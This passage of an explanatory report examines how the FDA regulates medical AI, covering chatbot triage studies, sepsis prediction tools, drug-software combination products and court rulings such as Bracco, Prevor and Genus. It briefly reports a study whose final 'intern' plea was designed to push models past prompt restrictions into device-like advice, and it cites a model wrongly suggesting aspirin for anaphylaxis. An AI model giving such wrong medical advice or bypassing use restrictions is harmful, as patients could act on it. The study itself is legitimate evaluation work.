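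The researchers next asked for advice on preventive care, then on an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from a user claiming to be an intern who didn't know what to do. They ran this sequence five times in each of five specialties, so each model gave 25 responses to each kind of request.

Neither model broke the rules in its final answers about preventive care. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice in 100% of its responses and Llama-3 in 52%. After the intern's plea, which the researchers designed to provoke violations, the rates were lower, at 80% and 36%.

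Both models are now old, and 25 responses is a small sample. The results also don't show that either company broke the law. The models did not follow a prompt that paraphrased FDA guidance, but software becomes a device through its intended use, and an answer that resembles a device's output is at most evidence of that use. The researchers seem to have moved toward this view. In the preprint's abstract, they described the output as violating FDA requirements. In the published abstract, they called it "device-like" and suggested that regulation is needed if hospitals formally deploy such models.

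It is also unclear whether perfect compliance would have been better. Some of the advice classed as device-like, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, was what any bystander should do. The researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but their table of examples shows Llama-3 suggesting aspirin for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither.

The FDA's 2026 leniency toward single recommendations makes the study slightly less relevant, but it does not affect the main finding, which concerned emergencies.

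Later studies show what newer models tell patients, but they are not replications because they did not score answers against the FDA's criteria. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) put 150 respiratory questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026. The prompt asked only for a clear and concise answer to a patient. On the 50 questions describing emergencies, ChatGPT recommended an acceptable level of care 84% of the time, Gemini 72% and Grok 62%. They recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8%, 16% and 22% of cases. General models thus routinely tell individual patients how urgently to seek care, and software that a company sold for that purpose would be a device.

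ChatGPT Health is a harder case, because OpenAI offers it specifically for health questions. The company launched it in January 2026, partly to advise users how urgently to follow up with a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) found that the system recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. That figure sounds worse than it is, because all 64 responses came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The prompt also forced a choice among four levels of urgency. In a separate set of 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke, the system never recommended too little care.

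Martin and Peile (2026), writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argue that ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis based on symptoms. Their case is much stronger than it would be against a general chatbot, because the FDA can point to what OpenAI has said the product is for and doesn't have to infer a medical purpose from the model's ability to answer medical questions.

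### Three sepsis tools

Some tools for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, do similar work but reached hospitals in different ways. Epic, which makes electronic medical record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it.

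Independent results were worse. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reported a pooled result of 0.65 from three studies. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so its predictions could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reported that the model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received treatment or tests.

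Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell slightly when the study counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The new version performed better than the old one at every site.

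It still raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis, or roughly three to seven false alarms for each correct alarm. The evaluation also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the definition within an hour and had no blood count yet.

Wong and colleagues mention no FDA authorization for either version. MedCity News (2026) reported that many AI tools for sepsis have operated without FDA review as general decision support software, and that Bayesian Health had just become the first to get FDA clearance for continuous AI monitoring for sepsis. Epic's model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes, so it apparently had no such clearance at that point.

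Two other companies went through FDA review. Prenosis obtained De Novo authorization for its Sepsis ImmunoScore in 2024, with specific requirements that continue after the product goes on sale, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Authorizes First AI-Enabled Test to Predict Sepsis*. Bayesian Health then used the ImmunoScore as the predicate for its 510(k) clearance.

| | Epic Sepsis Model, version 2 | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health's device |
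|---|---|---|---|
| Route to hospitals | Part of Epic's records software | De Novo, 2024 | 510(k), April 2026 |
| Patients | All adults in the emergency department or admitted | Adults with suspected sepsis and a blood culture ordered | All adults in the emergency department or admitted |
| Inputs | Data from the medical record | Up to 22 items | 115 items |
| Output | A score from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes | One score and one of four risk categories | A "Sepsis Risk High" flag, updated within an hour of new data |

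The ImmunoScore's accuracy is not directly comparable with that of Epic's model, because the ImmunoScore is applied to patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. Epic's model also scores many patients who are obviously not septic, and those are easier to rank correctly.

Epic's model and Bayesian Health's device are a better comparison. Both continuously monitor all adult patients using the medical record, and both warn the same doctors and nurses about the same condition. Yet Bayesian Health submitted its application on 6 March 2025 and waited almost 14 months for a decision, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). By August 2025, Epic's second version was already running in 731 hospitals.

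The FDA's guidance treats sepsis alarms as devices, and the model's scores triggered alerts at all four sites that Wong and colleagues studied. On a plain reading, both products therefore belong in the same category, and this gap comes from whether the company sought authorization and whether the FDA insisted on it, not from the legal categories. Obligations triggered by capability or use would have the same problem if nobody enforced them.

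It is less clear whether FDA review leads to better sepsis tools. Epic considerably improved its model after independent researchers published poor results for it, apparently without being required to. But more than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, three years after its replacement came out. Regulated manufacturers must have procedures for correcting faults in products already in use, which might have led some of those organizations to switch sooner.

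### Why the same model is not always the same system

Patients are affected by the whole system around a model, including the prompt, the documents the software retrieves, the screen that shows the answer, and the person who acts on it. Changing any of these can change how often the system is wrong and whether anybody notices. Companies that complain about unequal treatment tend to focus on the model.

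All four health systems tuned the second version of Epic's sepsis model on their own past patients before using it. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. A regulator that checked the model once, at the developer's office, would have learned little about how either hospital's version performed.

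A foundation model's performance also depends on how it is adapted. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted such models to medical images. No adaptation method was consistently best, and results varied with the task, the data and the evaluation setting. Only 24.5% of the studies had confirmed validation on independent outside data. A good result for one product built on a foundation model is therefore weak evidence that another will perform well.

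A model's accuracy also depends on the information the user supplies. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each of their scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. The extra findings raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, though they did not help with emergencies. A doctor usually has such findings and a patient at home usually doesn't, so the same model could be noticeably less accurate in a consumer app than in a clinic.

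Even a filter added on top of a model can affect how the law classifies a product. In a few of the preventive care tests by Weissman and colleagues, Llama-3 began to display device-like advice, then quickly replaced it with a refusal that complied with the prompt. A test of the model alone could therefore give a different result from a test of the product.

### A fairer comparison

This doesn't justify every difference in treatment. A fair test of the complaint would compare cases where the software does the same thing, the same kind of person acts on its output, and the consequences of an error are the same. If the legal route still differs, the difference has little to do with risk. By this test, the different treatment of the five heart-risk versions is justified in some cases but not others.

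The stricter treatment of the 24-hour score is easy to defend. If the score is wrongly low, a doctor may send home a patient who is about to have a heart attack, and there may be no second chance to catch the error. A wrongly low long-term score also does harm, but the patient will probably have other appointments and blood pressure readings. The cutoff between the two is unclear, however. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA has not said what time frame would qualify for enforcement discretion, so a company with a 30-day score has to guess.

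The difference between doctors and patients also tracks risk, but rather crudely. A patient's ten-year heart risk falls in the same category as an insulin dose, although an error in the dose can do serious harm within hours. Enforcement policy can soften this, but only if the FDA has a policy for the product.

Stricter treatment of genomic data is only partly justified. Adding a variant with no established link to heart disease may make the score less accurate, and the doctor has no good way of telling. Stricter treatment makes sense there because an error is more likely, even though the function, the user and the stakes are unchanged. The rule about file formats is harder to defend. A laboratory's named result does differ from a raw file, because it has been through an interpretive step. But the FDA also counts a file as a pattern when somebody has already filtered it down to disease-related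 variants, and by then much of the interpretation is done.

The difference in treatment is hardest to justify for wellness products. An app might give patients a blood pressure estimate for managing hypertension, while a wearable gives its customers the same estimate for "recovery". The sensor, the software and the user could all be identical. The seller's claim may influence what people do with the number, but both products carry the risk of false reassurance that the FDA raised with WHOOP. The difference in risk is therefore much smaller than the difference in duties.

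The FDA's preference for lists over single answers is little better justified, and it may be counterproductive for language models. When the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 general-purpose models, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but the models did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* (2026). Part of that gap may be because the list comes early, when less information is available. Still, a developer that switches from one answer to a list for a safer legal position could be choosing the output its model handles less well.

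A legal line can be worth keeping even if it is wrong in individual cases. Regulators could in principle assess the risk of every product separately, but that would be slow, and companies would not know their obligations until the assessment was finished. An engineer can tell in a minute whether software reads an image. A better objection to a crude rule is that an equally simple one would track risk more closely. That objection fails for the line between doctors and patients. It probably holds for the line for wellness products, because the FDA could ask what a false reading would lead a typical user to do, which is roughly what it did in its warning letter to WHOOP.

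### The case for pathways

Supporters of product pathways can point to what the FDA checks when a product goes through one. Suchi Saria, the founder of Bayesian Health, told MedCity News that the company spent years working with the agency, settling on reliable definitions of sepsis, testing the model across varied hospitals and patients, and examining risks such as missed cases and alert fatigue, in which staff see so many false alarms that they start to ignore them. Saria has an obvious interest in presenting the clearance as meaningful, but these are the right things to check in a sepsis alarm, as Epic's false alarm rate shows. A regulator that looked only at a model's general ability would have little reason to check them.

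Pathways also accumulate rules that later companies can use. Bayesian Health could apply under an existing category, "software device to aid in the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis", and compare its product with the ImmunoScore. Its labeling had to identify groups for which the device had not been validated, including children and patients who had undergone surgery within the past 90 minutes. A hospital that buys the device therefore has some guidance on when not to rely on it.

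The argument from specialist reviewers is sound but easy to overstate. The FDA organizes its reviewers by type of product, and the official named on Bayesian Health's clearance letter works in the division for renal, gastrointestinal, obesity and transplant devices. Sepsis can affect any organ, so it doesn't fit neatly into one specialty. The reviewers may well have had the relevant expertise or consulted colleagues who did, but the product's category doesn't guarantee that.

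Established categories can also expand to include devices that work differently. The FDA found Bayesian Health's device substantially equivalent to its predicate, the ImmunoScore, even though it uses about five times as many inputs, monitors patients continuously instead of making a single prediction, and covers patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis. Ong and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which each device differs slightly from the last until the newest has little in common with the one that regulators first examined thoroughly. They think language models could eventually be cleared on the basis of predicates that use no machine learning.

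Something like this may already have happened. According to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs, in December 2025 the FDA cleared the first medical device built on a large language model, a product from the company UpDoc. The agency classed it as a drug dose calculator, an established type, while UpDoc calls it an "agentic AI" platform. IntuitionLabs' account conflicts with MedTech Dive's report that no authorized device used generative AI as of September 2026. The sources may disagree because they define such devices differently, and the FDA's category doesn't help settle the question.

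Clearance is also weaker evidence than many doctors assume. Companies have tested almost all authorized AI devices only on accuracy or other indirect measures, according to epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026), a summary of a journal article covering almost 1,400 devices. An accurate sepsis alarm can still save nobody if doctors had already noticed the patients it flags. Pathways may still be useful, because an unreviewed product may have even less evidence behind it, but the benefit of going through one is smaller than the difference in legal burden suggests.

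The remaining argument for pathways is that they are predictable. This argument is strongest for products that closely resemble earlier ones and much weaker for software near a regulatory boundary. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find it hard to determine whether a software function is a device. Because the FDA can revoke its enforcement discretion, the company selling the long-term heart score has no duties that the agency enforces today, but it cannot be sure this will still be true next year.

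Better categories would not fix the problem that a language model can be used for more than its authorized purpose. The FDA authorizes a device for a specific purpose, and a conventional device can do little else. But if a hospital bought a language model that the FDA had cleared for estimating heart risk, staff could still ask it about a rash or an overdose. Weissman and colleagues found that a prompt was not enough to prevent a model from answering such questions. They suggest that engineers could find more reliable ways to restrict a model to its authorized purpose, or that the FDA could create a route for "generalized" decision support, perhaps by authorizing the company instead of each product. They concede that nobody yet knows how best to assess the safety and effectiveness of a system with such a broad purpose.

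## What happens when the AI comes with a drug?

Some companies supply AI software together with a medicine. The FDA must then also decide whether the software and the drug are legally one product, in which case one part of the agency leads the review of both. It may also treat what an app displays as part of the drug's labeling.

Suppose a model reads a patient's glucose sensor and recommends how much insulin to inject. A software company could sell it as a stand-alone app that works with any insulin of the right type. An insulin manufacturer could build it into a prefilled injection pen, or offer it as a separate app alongside its insulin. The danger of an overdose is the same in all three cases.

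### When software and a drug become one product

A *combination product* contains at least two of three things: a drug, a device and a biological product, a category that includes vaccines and blood products. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Product Jurisdiction* (2021) lists four forms:

1. The parts form a single item, such as a syringe with the drug already inside.
2. The parts are separate but come in one package, such as a vial of medicine with an empty syringe.
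3. The parts come in separate packages, but the labeling of one limits it to use with a particular approved product. The intended effect must require both, and the approved product's own labeling would have to change. This is *cross-labeling*.
4. The parts are both experimental and come separately, but the labeling of one limits it to use with the other, and the intended effect requires both.

Software can be part of a combination product only if it counts as a device. The FDA's *Combination Product Definition Combination Product Types* gives pills with embedded sensors as an example and excludes packages that contain only devices. An insulin app paired with a glucose sensor is therefore not a combination product, but a pen that contains insulin and runs the same model is.

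The manufacturer's separate app is harder to classify. Insulin normally works without an app, so the intended effect probably doesn't require both, and the two remain separate products. That could change if the manufacturer developed a dosing schedule that was safe only with the app's guidance and had to change the insulin's labeling to include the new schedule.

### Which FDA center leads the review

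The FDA has separate centers for drugs, devices and biological products. Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, it assigns a combination product to one of them according to the product's *primary mode of action*, the single action expected to contribute most to the product's overall intended therapeutic effects. FDA regulations define "therapeutic" to include diagnosis, so even software that never touches the body can have a therapeutic effect in this sense.

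The pen's insulin lowers the patient's blood sugar, and its device calculates and delivers the dose. The insulin almost certainly contributes more to the treatment, so the FDA center that reviews insulin would lead. That is still the drug center, although insulin has legally been a biological product since 2020.

This test depends on the source of a product's benefit, which may not be the source of its risk. If the insulin has been on the market for years and the dosing model is new, most of the open questions concern the model, but the drug center would still lead the review.

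The FDA uses a fallback test only when it can't tell with reasonable certainty which action contributes most. Under eCFR's *Designated agency component*, it first looks for other combination products that raise similar questions of safety and effectiveness, and chooses the center that regulates them. If there are none, it chooses the center with the most expertise in the new product's most significant questions. For a pen with an unfamiliar dosing model, that could well be the device center.

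The fallback test would arguably be a better starting point for products that contain AI, because it depends on what reviewers most need to find out. Its outcome would also be harder to predict, because a company usually knows which part of its product treats the disease but may not know which safety question the FDA will consider most significant.

Specialists from other centers can take part whichever center leads. The drug center can consult the device center, and the FDA can require separate applications for the parts, although the statute favors a single application where appropriate. The choice of lead center has more effect on the type of application and the evidence that goes with it.

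### How a company asks the FDA to decide

A company that is unsure which center will lead can file a *request for designation*. In no more than 15 pages, including attachments, the company must describe the product and all its known modes of action, identify the most important one, and recommend a center. The FDA's Office of Combination Products checks within five working days that the request is complete, and has 60 days from filing to decide. If it misses that deadline, the company's recommendation takes effect.

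A company that disagrees with the decision has 15 days to request reconsideration, in no more than five pages and with no new information. The statute also entitles it to a substantive explanation that refers to the scientific evidence. If the company proposes studies of whether chemical action matters to the primary mode of action, the FDA must work with it toward an agreed design within 90 days and consider the results. The provision covers no other studies, so a company that thinks the FDA has undervalued its software would get an explanation but no equivalent right to have new studies considered.

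### When an app's output counts as drug labeling

The FDA has a separate policy for *prescription drug use-related software*. This is software distributed by or on behalf of a drug company, whose output supplements, explains or otherwise relates to the text about one of the company's drugs. The policy treats that output as drug labeling.

The law defines labeling to include written or graphic material "accompanying" a product. In *Kordel v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held that a leaflet could accompany a drug even if the seller shipped the two separately. A screen that explains how to take a medicine serves much the same purpose as a leaflet.

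The FDA first proposed a policy on software used with prescription drugs in 2018. It published a draft, *Regulatory Considerations for Prescription Drug Use-Related Software*, in 2023 and replaced it with final guidance on 20 October 2026 (FDA, 2026). The final policy outlines when drug companies must submit app content to the agency, according to Reuters' *US FDA issues guidance on apps used with prescription drugs* (2026). RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on prescription drug apps* lists apps for asthma inhalers, symptom trackers, dose reminders and health coaching tools among the products the policy can cover.

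The 2023 draft distinguished FDA-required labeling, such as the prescribing information for doctors, from promotional labeling. A drug company could seek to describe its software in the required labeling by submitting evidence that a clinical outcome improved meaningfully in patients who used the software, compared with patients who took the drug alone. This standard, described in Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance for Regulatory Considerations for Prescription Drug Use-Related Software*, is harder to meet than the one most AI devices face.

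A company that didn't want such a claim could leave the app's output as promotional labeling. Drug companies generally have to send promotional labeling to the FDA when they first use it, but they don't need approval beforehand. The draft's strictest evidence requirement therefore depended on what the company wanted to claim for its software, so an app could give risky advice without having to meet it.

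The policy also depends heavily on who distributes the software. The FDA's 2018 proposal excluded software for use with prescription drugs if it was not distributed by or for a drug company. The FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support does not address drug companies' labeling duties or which requirements apply to device software within a combination product.

A tool for doctors can meet all four criteria that exclude decision-support software from device regulation and still create duties under drug law. For example, a list of diabetes treatments from clinical guidelines may create no FDA obligations for an independent company, but the same list may be drug labeling if an insulin manufacturer offers it and it discusses the company's insulin.

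One reasonable argument for treating the manufacturer differently is that it earns more when doctors choose its drug or patients use more of it. But the rule covers only one kind of financial interest. An independent developer could have other reasons to favor a product, and following bad advice is just as dangerous for a patient when it comes from a software company.

Some commenters on the 2018 proposal objected that treating an app's output as labeling stretches the law, according to AgencyIQ's *Following a 2018 draft framework, FDA unveils long-awaited PDURS draft guidance*. The objection is weak for a screen that explains how to inject a drug but stronger for a symptom diary, which may display little except what the patient typed in. ATA Action (2026), a telehealth trade group, supports the policy and considers it more flexible than the usual rules for combination products.

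Generative AI makes the labeling approach harder to apply. A company can send the FDA the fixed screens of a dose reminder, but it can't send every answer a chatbot might give about insulin. It could submit sample answers or describe the limits it has placed on the model, but neither would show the FDA the text a particular patient will read.

### One insulin model, three sets of rules

The table applies these rules to the insulin model, on the assumption that the model advises patients directly and analyzes a stream of glucose readings. Either function is enough to make it a device.

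| | Stand-alone app | Model inside a prefilled pen | Separate app from the insulin's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it | Device center | Drug center, which can consult the device center | Device center for the dosing function; drug labeling rules for the output |
| Evidence | Probably substantial equivalence to an earlier dosing device | Safety and effectiveness of the insulin and the model together | Same as the stand-alone app, plus better clinical outcomes if the maker wants the benefit in the required labeling (2023 draft) |
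| Changes to the model | Document all changes; seek new clearance for significant ones | Usually through the insulin's application, with prior approval for major changes | Device rules for the function; labeling rules for new output |

The stand-alone app has the most familiar route. IntuitionLabs' account of UpDoc's clearance as a drug dose calculator suggests that a dosing model can use an established device category. The developer could also ask the FDA to authorize a plan for certain future changes, so that those changes would not need new clearances.

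If the pen's manufacturer licensed a dosing model that the FDA had already cleared, and obtained the right to refer to the earlier submission, the agency could ask only for the data it still needed, including data on any added risks of combining the model with the insulin. This could save a lot of work, but the earlier clearance would be less useful if the manufacturer had since updated the model.

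Updates are probably the biggest practical difference. A software company may want to improve its model every few months, while drug manufacturers change their approved products much less often. The statute helps somewhat by letting the sponsor of a combination product meet with the FDA to discuss how to handle changes after approval and put any agreement in writing. The FDA can later depart from the agreement without the sponsor's consent only if a senior official identifies an essential new issue or finds that scientific evidence and public health justify it.

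The model's recommendations may also count as labeling if the model is built into the pen. The 2023 draft also covered software for drug-led combination products assigned to the drug center, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Drug Use-Related Software Back in the Spotlight*.

Some of this variation is sensible. The pen can act on the model's recommendation directly, so reviewers should test the two together. The separate apps are harder to distinguish because both tell the same patient how much insulin to inject and leave the injecting to them. The manufacturer's app faces extra rules because of who issued it.

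### Prevor's skin wash

The best-known court fight over these categories concerned Diphoterine Skin Wash, a spray that the French company Prevor developed for workers splashed with acids or alkalis. The liquid is about 96% water and 4% diphoterine, and comes in a pressurized can. It both washes the corrosive chemical off the skin and neutralizes it.

Prevor had marketed the spray abroad as a device since 1996. In August 2009 it asked the FDA to confirm that the spray was a device in the US as well, estimating that washing provided about 90% of the effect and neutralization about 10%. The classification affected the filing fee, which Fierce Biotech's *Court ruling against FDA enables more combination products to be classified as devices* put at $5,018 for a device and $2.34 million for a new drug in fiscal 2015.

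The FDA decided that the can was a device but the liquid was a drug, and that the drug center should lead. A device may not "achieve" its primary purposes through chemical action. The FDA read this rule to exclude any article that depended on such action "even in part" for any one of those purposes, and it counted neutralization as one of the liquid's two primary purposes.

Prevor sued, and in 2012 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington set the decision aside (*Prevor v. Food and Drug Administration*). She found that the "even in part" test would stop a product from counting as a device if it had even a trivial chemical effect, and that the FDA had not explained why neutralization was a primary purpose. She also noted that the FDA treated a similar product, a decontamination lotion with a sponge applicator, as a device-led combination. The FDA argued that the sponge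 itself scrubbed chemicals off the skin, while Prevor's can merely delivered the liquid. Collyer replied that the agency had ignored the force of the spray.

The FDA tried again in May 2013. It now described washing and neutralizing as two ways to achieve a single purpose, helping to prevent and minimize chemical burns. It also adopted a new test, under which a product was not a device if chemical action "meaningfully contributes" to its purpose.

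In *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2014), Collyer accepted the single purpose because Prevor had used that description itself. She rejected the new test because contributing to a result is less than achieving it. She also held that the FDA could not use interpretation to restore the law as it stood before Congress narrowed the exclusion in 1990, when it covered products that achieved "any" of their principal purposes through chemical action. But she refused to declare the spray a device and sent the case back to the agency a second time.

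The FDA reached the same result in its January 2015 letter, *Diphoterine Skin Wash, Request for Designation*. This time it used the statutory word, concluding that the liquid would "achieve" its purpose through chemical action, if it worked. Although Prevor had won twice in court, its product was still a drug-led combination. There appears to have been no later ruling.

The FDA's evidence was fairly strong by then. In one of Prevor's own beaker tests, bringing a strong alkali down to a pH of 9 took 68 ml of the liquid, compared with 149 ml of water. The agency also cited a standard for portable emergency showers, which must supply at least 20 gallons of water a minute for 15 minutes. Prevor's largest container held just over one gallon. If so little liquid can prevent a burn, washing is unlikely to be the main reason.

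The comparison with showers has a legal weakness. Collyer had written that the FDA must do more than show that the product would not work as claimed without chemical action, and the comparison shows little more than that. The agency's better argument was that neutralization stops the burn at its source by turning the corrosive chemical into a harmless one.

### What carries over to software

Software has no chemical action, so an AI model can't qualify as a drug under the test at the center of *Prevor*. The line between drug and device has become more important for physical products since *Genus v. FDA*, after which the FDA said it would regulate as devices any products that meet both definitions, unless Congress intended otherwise. The main dispute about software is whether it is a device.

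A later change to the statute doesn't help software companies much either. In 2016 Congress barred the FDA from finding that a combination product's primary mode of action is that of a drug "solely because" the product has any chemical action in or on the body. Insulin's chemical action also produces the effect the patient needs, so the drug center would still lead the review of the pen.

The argument about purpose still applies. If the manufacturer says the pen's purpose is to control blood sugar, the insulin clearly contributes most. If it says the purpose is to prevent dosing errors in people who already take insulin, the model's contribution looks much larger. The FDA might not accept the narrower description, but *Prevor* shows that the agency can hold a company to its own description.

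The FDA's method of comparing parts also applies to AI products. In its 2015 letter, the agency said that each part of a combination product has only one mode of action, and that the primary mode depends on which part contributes most. Once the FDA had classified the liquid as a drug, Prevor therefore could not count the liquid's washing effect in favor of device status. A company with an AI-guided pen would likewise have to show that the device part contributes more than the insulin, not just that the model makes the insulin much safer.

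A court might now examine the FDA's reading of the statute more closely. Collyer applied the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, but the Supreme Court abandoned it in 2024. Still, Prevor won on interpretation even under *Chevron*, and lost because the FDA could reach the same classification on the scientific evidence. The same could happen to a software company.

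No well-known combination-product dispute has centered on software or AI. Some may have taken place out of public view. The FDA told the court in *Prevor* that it generally can't release classification decisions containing trade secrets or confidential commercial information. For now, a company that wants to know how much weight the FDA would give a dosing model has to reason from decisions about products like sponges and spray cans.

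## What have courts said when similar products were put on different pathways?

The leading court decisions on unequal classification mostly concern physical products and laboratory work, and none deals with an AI model. They are still relevant because the judges had to decide when a regulator may treat similar products differently, and a company selling medical AI could make the same arguments.

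### Four heart-scan agents and two sets of tests

In the 1990s several companies were developing injections to make ultrasound images of the heart clearer. Each contained microscopic gas bubbles that reflect sound waves and later dissolve, and the patient then breathes out the gas. The FDA was reviewing three of these products as drugs and a fourth, FS069 from Molecular Biosystems, as a device. The makers of the other three sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided the case, *Bracco Diagnostics, Inc. v. Shalala*, in 1997.

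The companies complained mainly about testing. The table compares what the FDA's drug center required for one of their products, DuPont Merck's DMP 115, with what the agency's device center accepted for FS069. The comparison relies on the companies' account, which the FDA did not contradict.

| | DMP 115, reviewed as a drug | FS069, reviewed as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the images are accurate | Clinical trials in people | A study in dogs |
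| People exposed in safety testing | More than 500 | About 300 |
| Safety follow-up | 24, 48 and 72 hours after the injection | Once, at least 48 hours after |
| Blinding | Patient and sponsor did not know which agent the patient received | Everyone knew |

DuPont Merck put its extra costs at $1.5 million or more. Sonus, a smaller company, estimated that the drug center's requirements had added over $3 million to the cost of its clinical studies.

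The difference seems to date from 1987, when the FDA agreed to review Albunex, the predecessor of FS069, as a device. Bracco, one of the plaintiffs, attributed that to a "historical quirk", since Albunex originally included equipment for doctors to prepare the injection. In 1996 the FDA discussed moving Molecular Biosystems' products to the drug center. The company asked it not to, and the FDA left them where they were. The competitors learned of that decision only after they had sued.

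Judge Paul Friedman found the four products "identical in all material respects". Under federal administrative law, an agency must treat similar cases alike unless it has a legitimate reason not to, and the FDA had offered none. Friedman thought all four products probably met both the drug and device definitions, so the agency could choose either route, but it could not send them down "two separate tracks, one more treacherous than the other".

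The judge ordered the FDA to stop reviewing all four products until ten days after it answered the companies' petitions for equal treatment. The ruling was preliminary, and the FDA could still have tried to justify treating the products differently. But it still set Molecular Biosystems back, because the companies had expected the FDA to act on FS069 later that day.

On 28 July 1997 the FDA's deputy commissioner announced that the agency would regulate all ultrasound contrast agents as drugs, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA resolves ultrasound imbroglio, will regulate contrast agents as drugs*. The court lifted its injunction a week later. King & Spalding's *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. FDA* (2021) explains that the FDA chose the drug pathway because every agent met the drug definition, but only some met the device definition. The plaintiffs therefore won equal treatment, but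 not lighter testing requirements.

A company whose AI product faces stricter rules than a competitor's might want to cite Friedman's opinion, but by analogy it would have to show much more than a shared model. Friedman attached a chart comparing the four agents' composition, mechanism, proposed medical uses and the questions the FDA had to answer about each. Two products built on the same language model could match on mechanism and differ on everything else. An agency also needs only a rational explanation for treating similar products differently, which is a weaker standard than the test of whether the difference tracks risk. If a blood pressure app and a wellness wearable gave the same estimate, the FDA could point to the sellers' different claims, and a judge might well accept that.

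The two similar sepsis alarms are closer to the facts of *Bracco*, because Bayesian Health went through FDA review and Epic apparently did not. But in *Bracco* the FDA was reviewing both sides' products under different standards. Bayesian Health would be complaining that the FDA had failed to act against Epic, and since the Supreme Court decided *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce. *Bracco* is therefore most useful to a company whose competitor is also under FDA review.

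### Genus and the limits of uniformity

The FDA kept treating contrast agents as drugs for more than two decades. Then Genus Medical Technologies challenged the policy over Vanilla SilQ, a barium sulfate drink that coats the digestive tract so it shows up on X-rays. After inspecting Genus in 2016, the FDA told the company it was selling unapproved drugs. Genus replied that barium sulfate should be regulated as a device because it works physically, by absorbing X-rays.

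Genus estimated that device clearance would cost about $60,000, while drug approval would cost more than $500,000, plus over $186,000 a year to keep the products on the market.

The FDA agreed that Vanilla SilQ "appeared" to meet the device definition. But the product also met the drug definition, and the agency said it could choose between them. It chose the drug route because some other contrast agents do act chemically, and it wanted to regulate all contrast agents the same way.

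Genus won in the district court in 2019, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). Judge Karen Henderson noted that the device definition is narrower than the drug definition, and applied the old rule that a specific provision prevails over a general one. The FDA therefore may not regulate a product as a drug if it meets the device definition.

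The FDA's reading would also have let it move any device onto the drug pathway. Congress had built separate systems "carefully calibrated to products' relative risk levels", according to the opinion as quoted in Justia's *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021), and it would make little sense to let the FDA override them regardless of a product's risk.

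According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the court said expressly that it was not restricting the FDA's discretion to decide, "in close cases", whether a product meets the device definition. Vanilla SilQ might have been such a case. The judges said they did not immediately see how a contrast agent was an "instrument" or similar article, but they left the question open because the FDA had made no findings on it. Judge Cornelia Pillard agreed that the FDA had misread the statute but thought the majority had gone too far. She would have sent the case back for the agency to decide whether barium sulfate is enough like an instrument to count as a device, according to *Big Win for HP&M Client* (Farquhar and Koblitz, 2021), an account by lawyers at the firm that represented Genus.

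After that victory, the FDA started preparing to move some approved drugs to device status and planned to refund their fees. Congress then put contrast agents back on the drug route with a 2022 law that declared them to be drugs, along with radioactive drugs and over-the-counter drugs sold under the FDA's standard conditions. The FDA concluded that no further notices about the transition were needed.

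### When equal treatment and the statute conflict

Friedman's ruling in *Bracco* pushed the FDA toward one policy for all contrast agents, and the D.C. Circuit later found that policy unlawful. The FDA had cited *Bracco* in its defense, but the district court in *Genus* rejected the comparison, partly because *Bracco* had arisen in a different context, as FDA Law Blog's *Court Decides FDA Can’t Regulate Device as Drug* (2019) reported.

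The decisions are easier to reconcile if the duty of equal treatment applies only where Congress has left the agency a choice. Even then, a strict reading of the definitions would put contrast agents that do the same job in different categories, because some work chemically and others physically. Epstein Becker Green's *Genus Continues to Sow Confusion and May Prompt Congressional Action* warned that makers of similar products could end up under different FDA centers with different safety and manufacturing standards, which is roughly what Bracco and the others had sued over.

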